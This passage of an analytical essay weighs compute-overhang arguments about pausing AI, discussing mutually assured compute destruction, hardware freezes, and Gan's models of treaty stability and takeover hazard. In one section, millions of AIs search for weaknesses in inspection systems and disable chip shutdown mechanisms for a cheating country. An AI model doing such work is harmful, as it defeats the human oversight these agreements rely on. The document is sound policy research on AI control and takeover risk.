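In the plan, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030. By 2033 it is roughly 100 times larger, and takeoff would run 25 times as fast. By 2040 it is roughly 10,000 times larger, and takeoff would run 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The figure for 2040 is much less certain than the one for 2033. Under the plan, compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2033. Forethought uses the middle of that range, and the ends give speedups of about 240 and 1,600 times. If research speed grew only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's equation, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would make research 100 times as fast, and a year's progress would take just under four days.

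A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some work takes time no matter how many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, extra compute cannot deliver it on the first day. Let f be the share of the year's work that compute cannot speed up. With everything else going 600 times as fast, takeoff lasts

365 × (f + (1 − f)/600) days

If f is 1 percent, takeoff would take about 4 days. If f is 5 percent, it would take about 19 days, and no amount of compute could make it more than 20 times as fast. A one-day takeoff is therefore implausible, because it assumes that almost every delay is gone before developers have tried to remove them. But 19 days would still be far too short for a government to respond or for people to check much of the work.

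The backlog also includes algorithms. A country that broke the deal could immediately use every method the international body had published and banned. A second reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, worried that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superintelligence. Large data centres would then no longer be the right thing to inspect. Another reader replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, but a breakthrough would still do more damage in a world with 10,000 times as much compute.

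Forethought sees two dangers in this backlog. If the deal collapses, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The backlog also makes collapse more likely, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat first to avoid losing everything within a week. How much these dangers matter depends on how risky takeoff would be without the plan. If an uncontrolled takeoff is 99 percent likely to end in human extinction anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

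### Data centres that the other side can destroy

The plan includes a safeguard against this problem, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also run only while they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

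This has to work very quickly, because if takeoff lasts two weeks, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation may be too late. The cheating country could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack and rebuild with a head start. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to search for such weaknesses, and that no country should keep armed forces near its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would also have to trust China to destroy them.

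Forethought's main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation to prevent attacks, but the same fear would discourage a country from making the attack this plan requires. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them.

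Retaliation would have to destroy a cheating country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the country could soon replace what it had lost. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Retaliation would also weaken China relative to the United States. Under the plan, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent, but each country also keeps chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. China has 8 percent of these stored chips and the United States has 80 percent, so after mutual destruction China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States instead of more than half.

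Forethought tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This makes the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the world's industry before anyone checked whether it was real. A rule that needs such a threat for a decade is much more fragile than a rule under which there is little to destroy.

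### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Forethought somewhat tentatively favours the reverse plan, in which governments would ban new chip factories and additional compute, then let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal failed, developers would have only the chips that existed in 2030, so an intelligence explosion would run at its original speed instead of 25 or 600 times as fast.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to enforce a limit on chips. Governments can watch for new factories, control the machines and silicon wafers that chipmakers need, and inspect existing plants. They can also check satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a plant has closed. Limiting chips is easier than controlling ideas because few companies can make advanced chips. It would still be much harder politically than a pause on training, for the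 reason Belrose gave.

A hardware freeze may also slow algorithmic progress, as the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) agrees that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could, in many scenarios, gain 15 to 30 years on their own. That guess depends on experiments remaining scarce and necessary. If AI researchers can find better methods with a fixed number of chips, as roughly half of Tadepalli's simulations suggest, the explosion could still happen, and a freeze would only keep it from getting faster.

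The freeze lacks the advantages of Plan A. Developers would need better algorithms to make AI stronger, and AIs built with the most efficient ones may reason in numbers that people cannot read. Developers would have to learn to align these systems with help from weaker AIs than Plan A would provide. A hidden project could also copy leaked algorithms, which is not possible with a data centre, and its hidden chips would matter more when nobody else is adding any. Forethought suggests improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware.

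Its best argument for starting with the freeze is that the freeze would be easier to reverse than Plan A. If governments found that they could not make the new algorithms safe, they could build more chips, though this would take a while. If they started with Plan A and then found that they could not detect cheating, they would have to destroy data centres worth a large part of the economy. This is a strong reason to prefer the freeze, given how little anyone knows about either route.

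### Why an agreement weakens as compute grows

Growing compute can weaken a pause agreement even while everyone complies. Gan models two countries that both stop capability research, with one six months behind the other. The follower can catch up through its own research and by learning from the leader, and Gan assumes that the learning alone closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the follower cheats from the first day, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months. But its compute grows throughout the pause, so a secret project takes only 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. A longer pause therefore leaves the leader less time to detect the project and respond, even though the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed.

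Inspectors must therefore find cheating faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. Let m be the average number of times a month that they would detect an existing secret project, and w the number of months before it succeeds. They catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught. Cheating does not pay as long as

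2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), or mw ≥ 0.383

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. Together, these conditions require w to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and after that the agreement would leave both countries worse off.

These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan does not estimate them from data. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes.

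| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

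The date also depends on two less visible assumptions. First, the example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as well, and a 12-month lead is enough to win, the last month is 12.4. Second, Gan treats overtaking the leader's frozen model as a decisive victory. With Gan's own numbers, a follower that cheats at the start gets ahead during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first. The date therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

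Month 18.9 is thus no forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more reliable, since it needs only growing compute and a fixed willingness to pay for monitoring. Plan A's five-year pause would face the same pressure, though more slowly. Compute in the plan grows by roughly 60 percent a year during the pause, which is one doubling every 18 months. For two equally capable countries, where a 12-month lead decides the outcome, Gan's formula for the last month is

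(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, or half that of compute. At Plan A's slower growth, the date moves from month 12.4 to about month 31, roughly halfway through the pause. Cheaper monitoring or a greater fear of losing control of AI could carry the deal further. A hardware freeze would stop this clock altogether, because a late secret project would have no more chips than an early one.

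A country that pauses alone faces a tighter limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States halted. A purely American pause would therefore have to end before the backlog grew much beyond fourfold.

### Rules that keep the chips busy

The group's August 2026 proposals would require American companies to put their compute to specified uses instead of leaving it idle. Under the main proposal, at least 70 percent would serve outside customers and 25 percent would go to safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that research, with few exceptions, so that auditors do not have to judge whether a project is about safety. A company that used the 25 percent to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a safety share of around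 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

This leaves 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of the share in Gan's full-speed example. By Gan's equation, a laboratory that follows the rule for the first year of takeoff covers about 7 percent of the capability scale, instead of 29 percent. If the rule then lapses and the laboratory goes back to using half its compute for capability research, that research immediately has ten times as many chips and runs 3.2 times as fast. Takeoff ends 9.8 months later, compared with 11.2 months after a complete one-year pause. The group also assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, so actual progress under the rule would be somewhat faster.

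The group's other proposals store up different things.

| Rule | Left for capability research | What a company could release when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| All compute serves outside customers | Nothing | Its whole usual research share, plus any training data prepared in advance |
| At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | 5 percent | About ten times as much research compute |
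| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | No limit on chips | Research assistants up to nine months newer |
| A limit on the estimated risk per month | Whatever the limit allows | Faster methods that it had set aside as too risky |

The nine-month rule leaves no backlog of chips, because companies can keep using all of them for research. But if progress is fast, nine months of newer models could still be a large step. The risk limit might lead companies to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. The agreement would be worthwhile while it lasted, but it would leave a tenfold software overhang for the first company to abandon it.

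### Is compute that serves customers still overhang?

Whether pausing or slowing AI creates a dangerous backlog of compute depends on which jump one is worried about. Chips that serve customers already run AI workers, so they add little to the risk that thousands more will suddenly appear. But they do add to the risk that a developer will suddenly train or improve models much faster, because the developer can reassign them to that work. Gan notes that Anthropic says demand has usually exceeded its capacity, so taking chips from customers would reduce its revenue.

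The risk of losing customers is a weaker safeguard against a sudden shift to capability research than it seems. When the 70 percent rule ends, a laboratory that returns to Gan's usual shares needs another 45 percent of its compute for capability research. It can take 20 points from safety research without losing customers. The other 25 points come from customer service, which shrinks by about a third. If compute doubles every six months, the laboratory could avoid even that cut by holding customer service at its current level and putting all its new chips into research. It would then return to its usual split in about four months.

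Customer use therefore seems mainly to slow the release of the backlog. The effect is stronger if companies have signed long contracts, or if hospitals and governments depend on the service, than if users can leave at any time. Customer use may also enlarge the backlog, because the revenue pays for more chips. A pause that avoids a large backlog has to limit chip purchases as well as chip use.

### What the 2026 statements imply

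The calls to slow AI made in 2026 would create backlogs of quite different sizes. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Developing these tools would not slow AI by itself, so it would create no backlog. The letter does not specify whether governments should later use them to limit chips, training or the use of AI in research, and that choice would determine how much compute accumulates.

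In September, Pachocki went further and wrote that OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own when necessary. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, which outside auditors or governments could then enforce. Companies that wait keep receiving the chips they have ordered, so a backlog builds up. The backlog could have a large effect if Pachocki is right that compute is the main driver of progress. But each laboratory would resume scaling when it met the standard, so the whole backlog is less likely to be released on one day. This approach resembles AI Impacts' advice to replace a limit with safety tests. Pachocki also saw a case for training stronger models quickly, because defenders will need them against other AIs.

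In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a general pause. He proposed laws that would let the government block risky training runs and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 26 to 41 percent during such a wait. On Gan's assumptions, the extra compute would make research 12 to 19 percent faster afterwards if the laboratory did no capability research during the wait. The laboratory could continue that research with its older models, which would make the backlog smaller. A blocked training run could last much longer, and the compute set aside for it would keep growing until the government allowed the run or the company found another use for the chips.

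## Is it worth giving up time now for more time later?

Premise 5 of the overhang argument is that the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. With L early months lost, G late months gained and a late month worth v early ones, the trade pays if

G × v > L, or v > L/G

Nobody has measured how much late time an early start adds, or how much more useful that time is. But we can work out how large v has to be under different assumptions.

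### Where the trade breaks even

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant estimated that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring advanced AI only about half a year closer, because investment, better chips and the training of new researchers also drive progress and would speed up by less than a year. If so, for each year lost now, half a year is regained later, and that later time must be twice as valuable to make up for the loss. The table shows the results for other estimates.

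| AI looks better now by | Advanced AI comes closer by | Later time gained | A late month must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 1.3 early months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 early months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 4 early months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 1 month | 12 early months |
| 12 months | 12 months | None | The trade never pays |

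The participant thought that most safety work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though the average difference was smaller. Even so, the participant concluded that speeding up AI had probably been helpful until around GPT-3 and harmful since. The answer can change partly because v falls as takeoff approaches. A month in 2010 was worth far less than a month near takeoff, but a month just before takeoff is worth nearly as much as one just after it starts.

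A researcher at AI Impacts replied that faster progress now might not slow later progress at all. Preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies had found no sign that a large advance reduced the rate of progress afterwards. If AI behaves the same way, the bottom row of the table applies. The data were limited, though, and came mostly from technologies that were still improving exponentially.

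Early spending can also bring takeoff forward by much more than a year. In the earlier example where it does slow takeoff, it makes takeoff start about 6.6 years sooner. If takeoff then lasts ten months longer, as Davidson's figures implied, a month during takeoff must be worth about eight months before it for the trade to break even.

A pause does the reverse, adding time now but leaving less later. In Gan's model, a laboratory that stops for 12 months at the start of takeoff and then returns to its usual research share gets through the rest of takeoff 6.8 months faster. If all 6.8 lost months were equally valuable, the pause would be a bad trade once each was worth more than 1.8 months of pause. But only about 0.8 of the lost months fall in the second half of the capability scale. If only months in that half have extra value, each must be worth about 7.5 early months before the pause becomes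 a bad trade.

### Why late months may be worth more

Safety researchers can learn things from a powerful model that they cannot learn from a weaker one. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that researchers are limited in what they can test before AGI exists because they do not know which algorithms it will use. Once they have the system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress. Progress would then return to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

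The AI Futures Project also thinks time is much more valuable late in takeoff, because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Politicians may also pay more attention by then. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but that when such AI is closer, they will only have to look at what existing systems can do. Ord thinks this could make the United States and China willing to agree not to build superintelligence.

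The windfall supports premise 5 only if takeoff would otherwise be too short for researchers to collect it. On Bostrom's schedule, researchers who have only two months with the strongest systems miss most of the productive period, so extra months are very valuable. If they would have two years anyway, six more months fall in the phase where progress is no faster than it was before AGI.

### What only early months can provide

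Some research has to happen in sequence. If a safety method depends on five discoveries, and each takes a year and builds on the last, hiring five times as many people will not produce it in one year. A developer that brings takeoff forward loses time for this sequential research, and can make up for it later only if AI makes each step faster.

Suppose AI systems think s times as fast as people, but a fraction f of each step goes to waiting for something they cannot speed up, such as a long experiment. For this work, a late month is then worth

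v = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

early months. If AI thinks ten times as fast and a quarter of the time goes to waiting, v is 3.1, enough to justify giving up a year for half a year. If half of the time goes to waiting, v is 1.8, and the same trade fails. Even infinitely fast thinking could not raise v above 2 in that case.

Institutions also take time to build. The AI Futures Project's preferred form of regulation needs competent outside assessors who can estimate each company's risk, and the group expects it to take more preparation than its other proposals. If a government needs two years to train these assessors and give them access to companies, a takeoff that lasts six months longer won't make up for starting a year late.

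Laboratories may also face more competitive pressure in the later months. Ord points out that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. When progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory whose AI can improve itself could effectively get many years ahead. Its competitors then have a strong reason to use every month for capability work. A longer, smoother takeoff would ease this pressure, as advocates of the overhang argument hope, but the extra months help safety only if somebody uses them for safety work.

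### What an extra month does in a hazard model

Late months are also more dangerous to live through, and Gan's model includes that cost. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) is the step hazard of building a stronger one. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress gives a hazard per month. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves them.

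Safety research adds to S at the rate σ × y(s), where s is the share of compute it gets and

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/0.05)

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, the learning speed y is 1, and a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory also learns by studying the models it has released. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

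None of these inputs was measured. Gan bases the scale of the hazards and the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's judgments that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that outside risk assessment could reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the result of a year's pause. If H is the total hazard over takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.386. Three quarters of this hazard comes in the last three months.

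If the laboratory stands still for a month and then continues exactly as before, the total hazard falls by about

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Halfway up the capability scale, in month 15, it has fallen to about 0.036. After month 15.9 it is negative, so another month of standing still makes a catastrophe more likely.

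This is the opposite of what premise 5 requires. Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk in every later month, while an extra month late on exposes people to a dangerous model and leaves research less risk to reduce. For a month at the halfway point to be worth two months at the start, safety research would have to be about 3.2 times as productive in that month as at the start. One month before the end, the required figure is about 7.3 times.

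Gan tests whether better research tools change the best time for a year-long pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive over takeoff, the best time is still the beginning. If half of all safety knowledge goes out of date by the end of takeoff, the best time moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain over starting immediately. If both are true, the best time is month 9.2, and a pause then cuts risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

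The model starts at the Automated Coder, so it doesn't cover how productive safety research is in the years before. If research is much less productive in those years, months before takeoff could still be worth less than the early months of takeoff. The result is evidence against assuming that time keeps getting more valuable until the end.

### Learn first, then replay

Gan's main policy, called learn-then-replay, uses a backlog of compute for safety. The laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, while capability stays constant. It then replays its normal path, as described earlier, with an eighth of its compute and puts the rest into safety research until takeoff ends in month 30.

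At the fitted productivity, which matches the AI Futures Project's judgments, this schedule leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The table compares it with less demanding schedules.

| What the laboratory does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | 75% |
| Moves its research compute to safety for a year from month 1.5, then returns to its usual split | 20% |
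| Moves its research compute to safety for a year from the start, then replays its normal path | 15% |
| Puts all compute into safety for a year, then replays with the usual 5 percent for safety | 9% |
| Puts all compute into safety for a year, then replays with all spare compute in safety | 2% |

Gan's headline risk for the last policy is 8 percent, not 2 percent, because Gan calculates it with safety research only 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, the policy only just keeps the monthly hazard below Gan's chosen ceiling. Full speed would also be more dangerous than at the fitted value, with a risk of about 88 percent on the same equations.

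Most of the improvement comes from the year of learning, not from the backlog. If compute had not grown during that year and had then grown as usual, the laboratory would need half of its compute to repeat its normal path and could put the other half into safety. By Gan's equations, the risk would then be about 3 percent at the fitted productivity, compared with 2 percent with the backlog. At the lower productivity, it would be about 12 percent, compared with 8. The backlog helps only modestly because safety learning in the model depends on the share of compute it gets, not on the number of chips. If more chips also made safety research faster, the backlog would help more.

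Accumulated compute can lower risk if the laboratory spends it on safety and does not race. A laboratory that returns to its usual split between safety and capabilities work after the pause reaches each capability level sooner and with less safety knowledge. The possibility of lower risk is a direct objection to the claim that a compute overhang makes AI more dangerous, but it depends on somebody enforcing the slower pace.

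Learn-then-replay also depends on early lessons still working on much stronger models. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, the policy stays below the ceiling only if safety research is more productive than the fitted value. Under the strictest version, customers get nothing for 30 months, although their payments fund the growth in compute that the policy relies on. A less strict version, with 7.5 months of learning and more compute for customers afterwards, gives up 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services and leaves an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity.

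Safety research can also start early without delaying capability progress. In a companion paper, Gan takes the extra safety compute from customers and spends more of it at the beginning of takeoff. This cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is instead 25 percent, which is closer to some other forecasts, the same change cuts it to 14 percent.

### Does going faster add danger of its own?

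In Gan's model, a pause can lower risk even if safety research achieves nothing and the laboratory then rushes to catch up. In that case, a one-year pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory waits while its AI is still fairly safe and then spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises risk instead, because the AI in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

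This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show why that assumption matters. They study technology in general over the very long run. If the danger per month depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers total risk, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. If it depends on the speed of progress, let the danger per month grow with speed to the power ζ. At twice the speed, each stage takes half as long, so the total danger of that stage changes by a factor of

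2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ−1)

With ζ = 0 the danger halves, with ζ = 1 it stays the same, and with ζ = 2 it doubles. Gan's state hazard has ζ = 0 and the step hazard has ζ = 1. Anyone who thinks a rushed takeoff is dangerous in itself, for example because people make more mistakes in a hurry, assumes that ζ is above 1. Otherwise, the main harm from a fast takeoff in such a model is that people don't have time to do some of the safety work.

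Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can bring safer policies sooner. In the later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high.

That conclusion gives little support to using compute early. It concerns technology as a whole, and speeding up AI without speeding up defences against it could raise risk. The conclusion also depends on growth shortening dangerous periods, whereas the purpose of using compute early is to make takeoff longer. A longer takeoff means more months with powerful models in use, so people have to learn enough in those months to make up for the added danger.

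### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project notes that cutting research compute to a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at low capability, when the group thinks time is worth least. By Gan's equation, a laboratory that cuts research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its compute takes 30 months to finish takeoff instead of 18, but about 11 of the 12 extra months come in the first half of the capability scale. The laboratory still moves quickly by the end because compute and models both improve.

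A rule that only older models may help with AI research does the reverse, making progress faster at low capability and slower at high capability than under the constant cut. In Gan's model, though, whether slowing late reduces risk depends on what people learn from it. If safety research achieves nothing, the constant cut raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, while a rule requiring models to be 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. Both delay AI by up to a year, but the age rule keeps people at the most dangerous levels for longer.

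Gan also tests the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work. A constant cut that also gives safety research 25 percent of compute lowers the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The older-models rule ranges from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. Late slowing does best when stronger models make safety research more productive, or when the danger continues after takeoff. The AI Futures Project itself gives a reason to spend more time at low capability: competitors can steal or copy less from a weaker model.

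The best time for a delay therefore depends on the work it is meant to allow. Research that applies to many later models should start early, but tests of a particular powerful system have to wait until it exists.

### Hurry to AGI, then pause

Bostrom's paper sums up its combination of an early rush and a late pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It considers only the interests of people alive today, who will eventually die of other causes if AI does not extend their lives. In its simplest model, people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

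If waiting also makes AI safer, the answer depends on how fast the risk falls. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If launching AI now has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. Safety research may be too slow for that before AGI exists. The risk may fall much faster in the weeks or months after researchers have the actual system, so a pause then is often worthwhile. Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and that in some scenarios it is best to speed up beforehand to reach this period of faster safety progress sooner.

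This supports part of premise 5, since the time after AGI arrives is especially valuable. But much of the reason to hurry is that people die of disease and old age while they wait, which has nothing to do with making takeoff safer. Someone who gives great weight to future generations has much more reason to accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom leaves that perspective to future work and says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself imply particular policies. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as accelerationist and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

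Bostrom's advice also conflicts with the version of the overhang argument that opposes pauses. He lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, along with pausing too early and driving development underground. But a short pause creates only a small overhang. At the growth rate Gan assumes, available compute would grow by about 41 percent in three months, and researchers could use that time to study the system that the extra chips would improve.
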